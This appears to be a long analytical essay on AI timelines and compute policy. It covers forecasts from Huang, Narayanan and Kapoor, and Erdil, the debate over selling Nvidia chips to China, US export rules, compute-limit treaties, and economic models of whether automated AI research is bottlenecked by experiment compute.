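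*AI Is a 5-Layer Cake* (Huang, 2026) divides the industry into five layers, which from the bottom up are energy, chips, infrastructure such as buildings, cooling and networks, models, and applications. The economic value appears in the applications, and each successful one increases demand for every layer below it, down to the power plant. The industry has spent a few hundred billion dollars so far, and Huang thinks trillions of dollars of infrastructure are still to come. He told Patel that Nvidia is in the middle, between the electrons going in and the tokens coming out.

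Huang calls energy the "binding constraint" on how much intelligence the system can produce, which is a claim about quantity. A power shortage limits how many tokens the world's data centres can produce in a day, but it may not limit how capable the best model is, because one lab could still get enough power for one very large training run.

He is also relaxed about chip shortages, because he thinks no bottleneck in the supply chain lasts more than two or three years once manufacturers see the demand. His example is the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory, which people stopped worrying about after capacity doubled repeatedly for two years. Energy takes longer, and he called plumbers and electricians the hardest thing to scale up. A two-year bottleneck is minor for an industry that will build for decades, but it would cover the whole period in which the AI Futures Project expects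 research to be automated.

Huang sees the model as only one layer of AI, and not the most important. When Patel pressed him on sales to China, he answered that every layer has to succeed, above all applications. He also said that most advances in AI came from better algorithms and not just from raw hardware. People with short timelines agree, and conclude that AI systems doing research could soon produce those advances very quickly. Huang instead argues that the world needs many more programmers and that they should build on Nvidia's chips.

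At the All-In Summit in 2026, he described recursive self-improvement as a set of sensible engineering methods, including reinforcement learning, synthetic data and ways for a model to reflect on its work and accumulate skills, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. He said a company can use these methods internally but has to evaluate and test a product before releasing it, so the process stays under control. He accused some people of using the term as a weapon to suggest that the technology will spiral out of control.

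This uses the broadest meaning of the term and leaves out the case that worries people such as Christiano. If AI speeds up research inside a lab, each new model can help build the next before the public sees either, so tests at release do not slow that process down.

Huang also uses "AGI" loosely. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, his announcement about GPT-6 Astra was the second time in 2026 that he had declared AGI's arrival. At the summit he also said that superintelligence already exists in narrow fields, such as a self-driving car with a tenth of the human accident rate. He can say this without expecting a sudden break because he is thinking of a machine that does one job extremely well and needs a lot of equipment to do it.

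He has an obvious commercial interest, because Nvidia earns more if every country keeps building AI infrastructure than if one lab wins the race to AGI in 2027. Readers should therefore be careful with his forecasts of demand, but his interest does not make his account of the layers wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor, who do not sell chips, also think that the slow part comes after the model is built.

### Why adoption could be slow even if invention is fast

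Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, published *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large effects, but over decades. They distinguish four stages: the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, the adoption of those products by individuals and firms, and the slower reorganisation of work around them. Each stage has its own pace, and a breakthrough in methods does not automatically speed up the reorganisation of work.

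People who hold this view use electricity as their main historical case. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory, which also meant training workers and managing them differently. This took about forty years from the first power stations. Better motors would have shortened that only slightly, because most of the delay came from changing the factories.

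Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the health software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests, but an outside evaluation found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Developers often discover such failures only by using a system in the real world, and they can't safely do that at full scale from the start. Self-driving cars, for example, were introduced gradually, and each small deployment produced the data and trust needed for a slightly larger one.

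Dettmers, an enthusiastic user of agents, spent more than 100 hours building one to handle his email. By hand, an email took him a minute to read and half a minute to answer. With the agent, he needed 10 to 30 seconds to find and read its draft and about another minute to correct it. When he eventually timed both methods, plain Gmail was faster. He had more success with grant proposals, where an agent that asked him questions let him produce four pages in about an hour and a half. Agents have improved since he reported this in January 2026, but people still need time to review their drafts.

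He thinks the same effect will apply to countries. He says American companies bet that the best model will win the whole market, while China subsidises the use of models that are good enough. He prefers the Chinese approach because he thinks adoption limits the spread of AI more than capability does.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider recursive self-improvement largely irrelevant. If AI made AI research ten times as fast, new methods would arrive sooner, but hospitals, courts and factories would still change only as fast as their staff, budgets and the law allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence by itself gives an AI much power over the world. People have the same brains as their ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and institutions, and they will be able to use AI too.

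This is a good argument against expecting the whole economy to change in 2028. It is much weaker against the prediction that AI will automate AI research by then, because an AI lab has fewer reasons to adopt slowly than almost any other organisation. It writes the software, employs the users and needs no regulator's approval to let an agent run an experiment. By Anthropic's account, Claude came to lead about a quarter of the company's research and development within months.

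So recursive self-improvement can be fast inside the lab while adoption outside it is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that customers set the pace if the resulting AI affects the world mainly as a product. But if it can act through computers it already has access to, for instance by finding security flaws or designing better chips for its owner, much of the effect could come before most firms have reorganised.

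### Erdil's case for decades

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, which the research group Epoch AI published in April 2025, Ege Erdil put the full automation of remote work about twenty years away. Remote work means any job that a person can do entirely through a computer, so this milestone is close to AGI as defined here. Although his timeline is long, he expects AI to make the economy grow many times faster than it ever has after that point.

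Erdil expected a long wait because big new abilities in AI have come with enormous increases in compute. The systems of 2025 could reason well and write code, but they were still poor at pursuing a goal for weeks and staying coherent over long projects, and they handled visual input less reliably than people do. He expected progress on these weaknesses to need several more large increases in compute, and he doubted that clever ideas alone could substitute for that compute. Compute and algorithms have advanced together for so long that we can't tell from past progress how much algorithms would have improved without the added compute.

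Companies also have to pay for growth in compute. If a company spends $10 billion on computing this year and doubles that every year, it will be spending about $10 trillion a year after a decade, or roughly a third of the annual output of the United States. Investors can't fund that on the expectation of future returns alone, so AI would first have to earn trillions of dollars by doing useful work across the economy. Slow adoption therefore slows hardware growth, because it leaves companies with less revenue to buy chips.

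Erdil and Matthew Barnett also argued, in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), that research accounts for a much smaller share of economic growth than people assume, and that economies grow largely because workers get more and better equipment. They expected AI to automate many ordinary jobs before it fully automated research, since a researcher needs most of the skills those jobs require and others too.

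Events at the AI labs count against part of this argument. Coding and AI research seem to be among the first kinds of work AI is taking over, partly because labs can check the results automatically and partly because they chose to start there. Agents have also improved at long tasks faster than a slow accumulation of compute would suggest, as the growth in METR's time horizons shows. However, research is not yet fully automated, and Erdil could still be right that the last few skills will take the most resources to automate.

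Erdil accepts recursive self-improvement but expects the loop to be slow because it depends on the physical economy. In his account, AI earns money by doing ordinary work, the money pays for more chips and power plants, and the additional compute lets AI do more kinds of work. Eventually AI and robots build much of that equipment themselves, and growth becomes explosive. A lab with brilliant software but a fixed number of chips would have only a small part of this loop. Erdil still gives a 10 to 20% chance of a very large software intelligence explosion within three years, which is high for someone whose central case runs for decades.

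## Why short timelines can make chips matter more: the dispute over sales to China

Many of the people with the shortest timelines are also the most eager to keep advanced chips out of China. They expect AI to take over AI research, and they think a country that is behind in chips will then fall behind in software too.

### Aschenbrenner and Amodei

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, made this case in June 2024 in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". By AGI he meant roughly a model that could do the work of an AI researcher, so his date is close to the one the AI Futures Project now gives for SAR. He expected labs to put such models to work on AI research at once and make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. He estimated that the chips of 2027 could run the equivalent of about 100 million human researchers.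 He expected research to speed up perhaps tenfold, rather than thousands of times, because the models would have to share limited compute for experiments.

Aschenbrenner concluded that the United States should build the largest clusters at home and guard them. He thought superintelligence would give a country a decisive military advantage, so a lead of even a few months could matter. He also wanted a lead for safety, because a country that is a year or two ahead has time to slow down when its models become dangerous.

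Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, used similar reasoning to argue for export controls. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that was cheap to train, many people concluded that controls on chips had failed. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that labs spend any savings on training smarter models, so greater efficiency does not reduce their demand for chips. He expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get millions of chips, he argued, both it and the United States would have such AI. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have it, at least for a while, and they might make their lead last because AI can help to make better AI.

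The last step depends on self-improvement. Without it, a one-year lead is still worth about a year when the next model comes out.

Amodei returned to the subject in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He thought China was several years behind in mass-producing advanced chips, and that the critical period would probably fall within those years. He wrote that selling chips to China to spread American technology was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the casings.

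Amodei has kept to this position since. In July the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that ranked above most American ones, and critics accused Anthropic of lobbying against open models. Amodei denied that he wanted to ban them (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO denies seeking open-weights ban, outlines national security priorities*). According to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026), he objects to selling chips to China. In September he wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, and asked for further restrictions. The Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online called this hostile and commercially motivated in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Anthropic does compete with Chinese labs, so it would benefit from the restrictions, just as Nvidia would benefit from lifting them.

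### How AI researchers turn chips into research

More chips don't give a lab more human researchers, but they do let it run more copies of an AI researcher.

Suppose research output is the square root of the product of labour and experiment compute. If a lab with a fixed human staff doubles its chips, it gets about 1.4 times (√2) as much research. If AI does all the work, doubling the chips doubles both the number of researchers and the compute for their experiments, so the lab gets twice as much research. With ten times the chips, the human-staffed lab gets about 3.2 times as much research and the automated lab gets ten times as much.

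Real gains would be smaller because researchers working in parallel often duplicate each other's work. But even a reduced advantage can grow quickly. Two labs might start with equally good algorithms, with one having ten times the chips but doing research only three times as fast. If algorithms normally become three times as efficient in a year, the slower lab's would improve threefold and the faster lab's 27-fold. Over that year, the faster lab's advantage in effective compute would grow from 10 times to 90 times.

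This calculation assumes that ideas don't become much harder to find and that the slower lab can't copy the faster one. The second assumption hasn't described AI well so far.

### What Patel and Huang argued about

In April 2026 Patel challenged Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, on chip sales to China. Patel said he did not know what he thought about the sales and was playing devil's advocate. He had already argued the other side with Amodei, asking why America and China couldn't both have powerful AI.

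Patel started from what AI could already do. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it was keeping from the public because the model was so good at finding security flaws. By Anthropic's account, it had found thousands of serious ones across every major operating system and browser, including one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, for 27 years. Because an American company built such a model first, others had time to patch their software. Patel cited estimates that China has about a tenth of America's computing power, and argued that with more it might have been first. Chips also matter after training, he said, because a million copies of an AI hacker are far more dangerous than a thousand.

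Huang answered that China already had enough computing power. He said Mythos had needed a "fairly mundane" amount. China's best factories use a 7-nanometre process, which is older than Nvidia's, but he considered their chips roughly as good as Nvidia's Hopper and said Huawei had shipped millions in a record year. He argued that China could make up for slower chips by connecting four or ten times as many, because it has abundant electricity and empty, fully powered data centres.

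Patel replied that Huawei's 910C had only a third to a half of the performance of Nvidia's H200, the best Hopper chip. He also pointed out that if China has so much spare energy, every chip it buys adds to its computing power. This is a good answer, because a country with spare electricity is limited by its supply of chips.

Much of the argument was about whether compute matters as a threshold or at the margin. Huang said export controls could work as Patel wanted only if China had no compute at all. Patel said there was no threshold and that any additional compute helps train a better model or run more copies of it. Huang asked him to acknowledge in return that any additional sale helps the American technology industry, but Patel would not.

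In favour of sales, Huang said that half the world's AI developers are in China and should keep writing software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Computing platforms are hard to leave, as the long lives of the x86 and Arm chip designs show. China also produces more open models than any other country. Huang argued that if those models ran best on Huawei's chips, countries in the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia that adopted the models would choose Huawei's hardware too. He said that releasing DeepSeek on Huawei's chips first would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States.

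Patel doubted that customers were so locked in. He noted that Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, and that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China without keeping Chinese competitors out. Huang answered that a chip is not a car. When Patel asked how Nvidia's chips could be so much better if China would do as well without them, Huang said that buyers with no better choice take the only one they have. His answer is consistent, but it doesn't remove the downside Patel was asking about. Huang came close to accepting that downside when he said that "of course we're going to send them compute", and that America would gain more from spreading its technology.

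Patel said China might eventually manufacture more chips than anyone, but that there were a few critical years before then. When Huang asked which years he meant, Patel said the next few, when models would be able to carry out these cyberattacks. Huang replied that in that case the world's models should be built on American technology during those years. Patel was still talking about who would have a capability first, and Huang about whose platform people would use.

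### Mowshowitz's criticism, and a better defence

In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, Mowshowitz calls Huang's arguments very weak, though he discloses that he owns Nvidia shares. He thinks the case against sales to China is overwhelming for anyone who believes in superintelligence, but that Huang would be wrong even if AI remained an ordinary technology. Both men had agreed that GPUs were scarce. Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so a chip that went to China was one that an American customer didn't get. In China it would run Chinese models and applications on Chinese electricity, and Mowshowitz can't see why Americans should count that as a victory for their "stack".

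The argument about scarcity was strong in April, but it would weaken if the falling rents that Parekh described in November became widespread. Even then, the sale would add to China's computing power.

Mowshowitz also argued that Beijing wants China to make its own chips and would restrict Nvidia whenever Nvidia's sales threatened Huawei, so those sales could help Chinese AI labs but never do much to hold back Chinese chipmakers. Later events support him. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that Beijing was approving deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent one at a time. Most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland, and Chinese-made chips were taking over the market.

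Huang wanted American and Chinese researchers to agree on what not to use AI for. Mowshowitz supports such talks but thinks a promise not to use AI for cyberattacks would be nearly impossible to enforce, especially if Chinese labs release their models openly and North Korea can download them.

Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thought the comparison with x86 and Arm was Huang's strongest point. But Wildeford also thought it worked against Huang's case, because developers already depend on CUDA even without further sales to China.

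A stronger case for sales than Huang's is about the chip industry over ten or fifteen years. When the United States stops Nvidia from selling to China, Chinese customers buy from Huawei instead and fund its next generation of chips. If AI will matter for decades, a strong Chinese chip industry in 2035 may be a bigger problem than a limited number of older American chips in 2026. The United States can sell those older chips and keep the newest for itself, which Huang said he wanted. Mowshowitz mentions another argument from David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, that Nvidia's hardware brings American models and applications with it. This argument is weaker because Chinese companies have good models of their own and little need to import American ones.

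Beijing's import licences are some evidence for this defence, because officials probably would not ration the H200 unless they thought it would hurt domestic chipmakers. But rationing also keeps sales too small to hurt them much.

One of Mowshowitz's readers suggested, in defence of sales, that China has less reason to risk a war that would destroy Taiwan's chip factories if it can buy the chips they make. Huang did not argue this, and a capped number of older chips seems unlikely to change China's decision. Dean Ball, a policy writer who also found Huang unconvincing, regretted that young researchers can hardly be taken seriously in AI policy unless they support export controls. If he is right, the case against controls may be underdeveloped.

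### What the United States allows

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, relaxed its policy in January 2026 and tightened it in November. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials now review sales to China of chips up to roughly the level of the H200 case by case, instead of presuming refusal. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them, which partly answers Mowshowitz's point about scarcity. China may receive at most half as many units of a chip as American customers have, and an independent American laboratory must test each shipment. More powerful chips, such as Blackwell, still face a presumption of refusal.

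BIS approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, while companies had applied to sell 3.4 million, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the approved chips had reached China, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China in its third quarter. It had stopped shipping by the time its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, reported these sales to analysts on 17 November, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

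Two days later, a new rule restricted renting chips abroad. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides a Chinese-owned company with more computing power than about 760 H200s (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, except those to most American-owned customers. Data centres that were already serving large Chinese customers have until February 2027 to get a licence.

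In early December 2026, an American company can still sell H200-class chips to China with a licence, but Nvidia isn't doing so. The policy is not settled. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, describes a choice between bargaining with China over technology and enforcing the controls strictly, and considers a middle path more likely than either. It treats recursive self-improvement as central to the debate.

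### One shipment, two verdicts

BIS approved 75,000 H200s for each of several Chinese companies. If a shipment of that size all went to one AI lab in early 2027, and the lab already had the equivalent of 150,000 H200s, it would gain 50% more compute.

Someone who expects SAR in 2027 will ask what the lab could do with these chips that year. If people still did the research, the square-root formula gives 1.22 times as much output, so a year's work would take about ten months. If AI did all of it, the lab would have 50% more researchers and 50% more compute for experiments, so the work would take eight months. If an American lab needed six months to reach the same point, the shipment would in this second case cut its lead from six months to two. Someone with this view would refuse the licence because the American lab would have less time to patch software, test its models or slow down.

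Someone who expects slow diffusion to 2040 will judge the sale over a much longer period. The chips will probably be worn out or obsolete by the early 2030s. If the lab's computing grows by 50% a year, it will have almost 200 times as much in 2040 as in 2027, and the shipment will no longer affect what its models can do. The sale might still matter because it would bring Nvidia about $2.25 billion, at an assumed $30,000 a chip, that might otherwise have gone to Huawei, and because it would keep the lab's engineers writing for CUDA. This person will probably approve the licence if the buyer is a civilian company.

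But a timeline alone doesn't determine whether someone would sell chips to China. The person with the long timeline might refuse because of what AI can already do, which was Patel's argument.

For the person with the short timeline, the value of refusing the licence depends largely on whether the controls work. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have already reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI (2026). With servers and cooling, 75,000 H200s might need around 0.1 gigawatts, so the chips already in China would equal about fifteen such shipments. If smugglers can supply the lab anyway, refusing the licence achieves little, and catching smugglers is a better use of effort. EconoTimes' *U.S. Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that lawmakers are now examining whether officials mishandled one suspected case in Singapore.

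Chinese chip production matters to people with short and long timelines, but they care about different years. By Patel's comparison, replacing the shipment would take 150,000 to 225,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. Wildeford estimated in April that Huawei could meet only 1 to 4% of Chinese demand, so most of those chips would have to be diverted from other Chinese customers. Refusing the sale would then have a real effect in 2027. If Huawei could make enough chips that year, refusal would only move the order to Huawei, and even someone with a short timeline might prefer to sell. Someone with a long timeline cares more about how many chips Huawei can make in 2035, and whether refusing sales now speeds up its growth.

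Theft can also change the conclusion about chip sales. If a Chinese lab stole the weights of a finished model, it could skip the training but would still need chips to run it, so limits on chips would matter more. If it stole better training methods, it could do more with each chip, so a shipment of chips would be more valuable to it.

Copying can also weaken the case for controls. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported that Anthropic complained in July that Chinese rivals were closing the gap by distillation, or training a model on the output of a stronger one. If a lab with a tenth of the chips can stay close behind by distilling, chips give less of an advantage than the calculation of a 90-fold lead suggests. Supporters of controls can answer that distillation requires access to the stronger model. A lab that used its best models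 only for its own research would give rivals nothing to distil, and its lead could widen until someone stole the weights or methods.

### Limiting chips to slow AI down

Some people want to limit compute for everyone, so that AI companies have time to make their models safe. Amodei sees export controls as a step towards this. At Davos in January 2026 he said that if the United States didn't sell chips to China, the pace of AI would be a matter for him and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and he was confident they could work it out. His argument assumes that China can't catch up using its own chips in the meantime.

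An agreement that included China would need a way to check what each side was doing. Chips are the easiest part of AI development to check, because they are physical, a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones, and large clusters use a lot of electricity. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors could later test whether the snapshots matched the training run the developer had declared, and trace chip sales to look for undeclared clusters.

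Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, drafted a much stricter agreement in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, roughly a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, and require countries to monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The monitoring threshold is so low because a few hundred chips can reach the training limit within months. Assuming an H200 runs at 40% of its capacity, it does about 400 trillion operations a second, so 290 of them would reach the limit in 100 days, and the 75,000 chips in the example would reach it in less than ten hours.

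Better algorithms gradually make such a limit less effective. If they become three times as efficient every year, then after four years a run of 10^24 operations achieves what would have taken 81 times as many at the start. In a software intelligence explosion, this could happen within months. A limit on training runs would also leave a lab free to use the rest of its chips for automated research. The institute's draft therefore restricts research into better algorithms too, but inspectors would find it much harder to check for such research than to count the chips in a building.

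People who support both export controls and a future agreement therefore face an awkward choice. Chips sold to China now would be harder to bring under control later. But if refusing to sell them leads China to build a complete chip industry of its own, inspectors will no longer be able to count China's chips by tracking sales from Nvidia and its suppliers. That industry would probably still be too small to matter much for a pause in 2027, but it could be the main obstacle to one in 2035.

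## Whether AI researchers can make up for scarce compute

An export rule, a treaty or slow chip production can leave a lab short of compute, but the shortage slows AI research only if researchers can't work around it. Suppose a lab uses AI systems to multiply its number of researchers by a thousand but gets no extra chips for experiments. People who expect a software intelligence explosion think its research would become many times faster, while sceptics think it would speed up a little and then stall.

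Sceptics point out that machine learning is experimental, so researchers usually have to train and test a model to learn whether a change helps. Better researchers waste fewer experiments, but once no experiments are wasted, adding researchers can't help. If good ideas also get harder to find, the same number of experiments will yield less every year.

A thousandfold increase in research labour is plausible. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens that OpenAI can generate in a day by the 500,000 or so that a model produces on a research task of up to eight hours. If an expert-level AI takes no more compute to run than today's models, that is equivalent to about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that frontier companies employ.

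Those 20 million would occupy all the chips OpenAI uses to run models, including the ones that serve customers. If the amount of hardware is fixed, chips used for AI labour are unavailable for experiments. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, as Cunningham and colleagues note.

### A formula for the bottleneck

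Both sides usually argue in terms of a standard formula from economics, the constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [aL^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, L is research labour (human and AI together) and K is experiment compute. All three equal 1 today. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is the importance of labour relative to compute. The exponent ρ (rho) sets how easily labour and compute can replace each other, and the corresponding elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

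If ρ is above 0, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can bring progress to any speed on the same chips. If ρ is below 0, they are complements, like cooks and ovens. Extra cooks help at first, but one oven can bake only so much. Progress then can't exceed (1 − a)^(1/ρ) times today's pace, no matter how many researchers the lab adds or how clever they are. If ρ is exactly 0, progress has no limit, but each addition of labour helps less than the last. With equal weights, this case gives the square-root rule used in the H200 shipment example.

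If a = 0.5, ρ = −1 and the lab gets ten times the labour, the labour term is 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.05 and the compute term is 0.5. They add up to 0.55, and raising that to the power −1 gives a pace of about 1.8. As labour increases further, the labour term shrinks towards zero and the pace approaches 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
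| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no ceiling |

*Pace of software progress relative to today, with compute fixed and a = 0.5.*

The rows' predictions differ little for the first tenfold increase in labour, and the 1.7-fold speed-up that forecasters inferred from METR's report on Anthropic is compatible with all of them. At a thousandfold increase, the predicted speed-ups range from 2-fold to 32-fold. Two people can therefore agree about everything the labs have seen so far and still expect very different speed-ups once AI does all the research.

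The weight on compute also matters, and a = 0.5 is only a convenient assumption. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put it at about two thirds. This lowers the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to 7.6. Even at ρ = 0, ten times the labour raises the pace only 2.2 times. In their calculation, allowing for compute cuts the returns to research to about a third, which is too low for an explosion, so a lab's progress could fade even without a hard ceiling.

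### What the labs' spending suggests

Most estimates of ρ come from ordinary industry, where K is machinery. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought discusses these estimates, which range from −1.2 to −0.15 and imply ceilings between about 2 and 100. The critics he was answering had used −0.4, from a study of American manufacturing.

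Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI labs instead. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. They assumed that a lab chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute that can do its research. Such a lab will shift towards compute when compute becomes cheaper relative to salaries, so they could estimate σ from the size of the shift. If the relative price of compute falls by 10%, σ is about 2.6 if the lab responds by using about 30% more compute per employee, and 0 if it doesn't change its mix.

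Whitfill and Wu first measured K as raw compute and got a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes, with no ceiling. They then measured K as the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest training runs, and got −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the lab can also run more of these large experiments.

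The same purchases can support both answers, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose salaries stay the same, the price of compute falls to a tenth, and the largest training run becomes 100 times as big. The lab responds by buying 100 times as much compute per researcher. If K is measured as raw compute, this response to a tenfold price drop implies that compute and researchers are good substitutes (σ = 2). But an experiment the size of the largest run now costs ten times as much as before, and the lab still buys the same number per researcher. Measured in these experiments, σ is 0, because the lab has not used people to replace any of them despite the higher price.

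The right measure therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu give one reason to doubt the raw-compute version. If that version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed σ, but it changed σ completely.

The large-experiment version also has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments a lab could run never changed. A wrong but constant ratio would not affect the estimate, but they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time. It is also unclear which compute counts as research and which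 as training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You that only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to final training runs.

The other data are rough too. The headcounts include sales and office staff, many of the salaries come from job advertisements and websites such as Glassdoor, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each lab was using. They repeated the analysis for DeepMind alone, for the years since 2020, and without 2024, and found the same contrast each time. But when they calculated compute prices differently, the raw-compute σ fell to 0.89, which is close enough to 1 that the true value could be on either side. Taken literally, 0.89 makes labour and compute mild complements, with a ceiling of around 300 times today's pace if the two are weighted equally. The study is stronger evidence that the choice of measure matters than for either estimate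 of σ.

### Davidson's replies, and the objections to them

Davidson thinks researchers could learn enough from smaller experiments. They already do this to some extent by training a series of small models and extrapolating the trend to a large one. If AI researchers become better at extrapolating, a lab can run many more useful experiments on the same chips.

The objection is that some improvements hardly show up in small models. The transformer gives large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute, so a lab that could run only tiny tests might have overlooked it. Whether improvements carry over from small models to large ones is a key crux of the debate, according to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a handful of scale-dependent changes like this may account for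 much of the measured efficiency gain.

Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme version in which a model's capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. With 100 units of compute, raising quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further to 1,000 does nothing until the lab gets more chips. They also offer a good answer to this worry, which is that labs may have discovered methods that work well at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. A lab with fixed hardware would have a strong reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do to some extent, though nobody knows how many such methods exist.

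AI researchers could also choose better experiments, design them more carefully and stop failing ones early. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* objects that if experiments are scarce and an AI's ideas are no better than those of the best people, the lab should use its chips to test the best people's ideas and run no AI researchers at all. The article is right that a lab that can test only a hundred proposals gains little from a million mediocre ones, but its conclusion goes too far, because an AI with ordinary ideas can still save compute by catching a bug before a run starts.

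The evidence on AI's judgement is mixed. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems can, in some situations, predict better than human experts which research ideas will work. But Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, then roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements, at about $2,500 in labour for each 1% gain in speed. The agents' result comes from a single run. METR published it in July 2026, so newer models may already do better.

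Large numbers of AI researchers bring another problem, separate from compute. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) explains that two factories can make twice as many cars as one, but two teams that make the same discovery have made only one. Some work also has to happen in order. A frontier training run can take three months or more, and a thousand extra researchers can't get its result before it ends.

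Experiments also need less compute as algorithms improve. If a lab's methods become twice as efficient, it can train twice as many test models of a given ability on the same chips. Davidson argues that this weakens the bottleneck objection, because the number of experiments the lab can run then grows along with its supply of researchers.

A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the frontier are informative, and that the frontier moves. Suppose a lab has enough compute for 100 runs the size of its best model. After its methods become twice as efficient, it can do 200 runs that reach the old level of ability. But its next model will use the same compute as before to reach a higher level, and the lab still has enough compute for only 100 runs of that size, so it can't do any more experiments at the frontier. The lab could avoid this for a while by holding its best model's ability steady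 and reducing the compute needed to run it, which would at least let it run more AI researchers.

Davidson replies that if near-frontier experiments were a true bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer of these experiments, but progress didn't slow. This is a real difficulty for anyone who thinks σ is close to zero. But if much of the measured progress came from scale-dependent methods, as Epoch AI suspects, then growing compute helped produce it, and past progress would be a poor guide to a lab whose compute had stopped growing.

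He also doubts that estimates from factories apply to AI research. The data usually come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to give values of ρ closer to 0, perhaps because firms eventually find production methods that suit their new mix of workers and machines. Factories took years to do this, but fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise a lab in days or weeks. This assumes that reorganising a lab takes only thought. If the lab has to run experiments to find out which new methods work, scarce compute will slow the reorganisation too.

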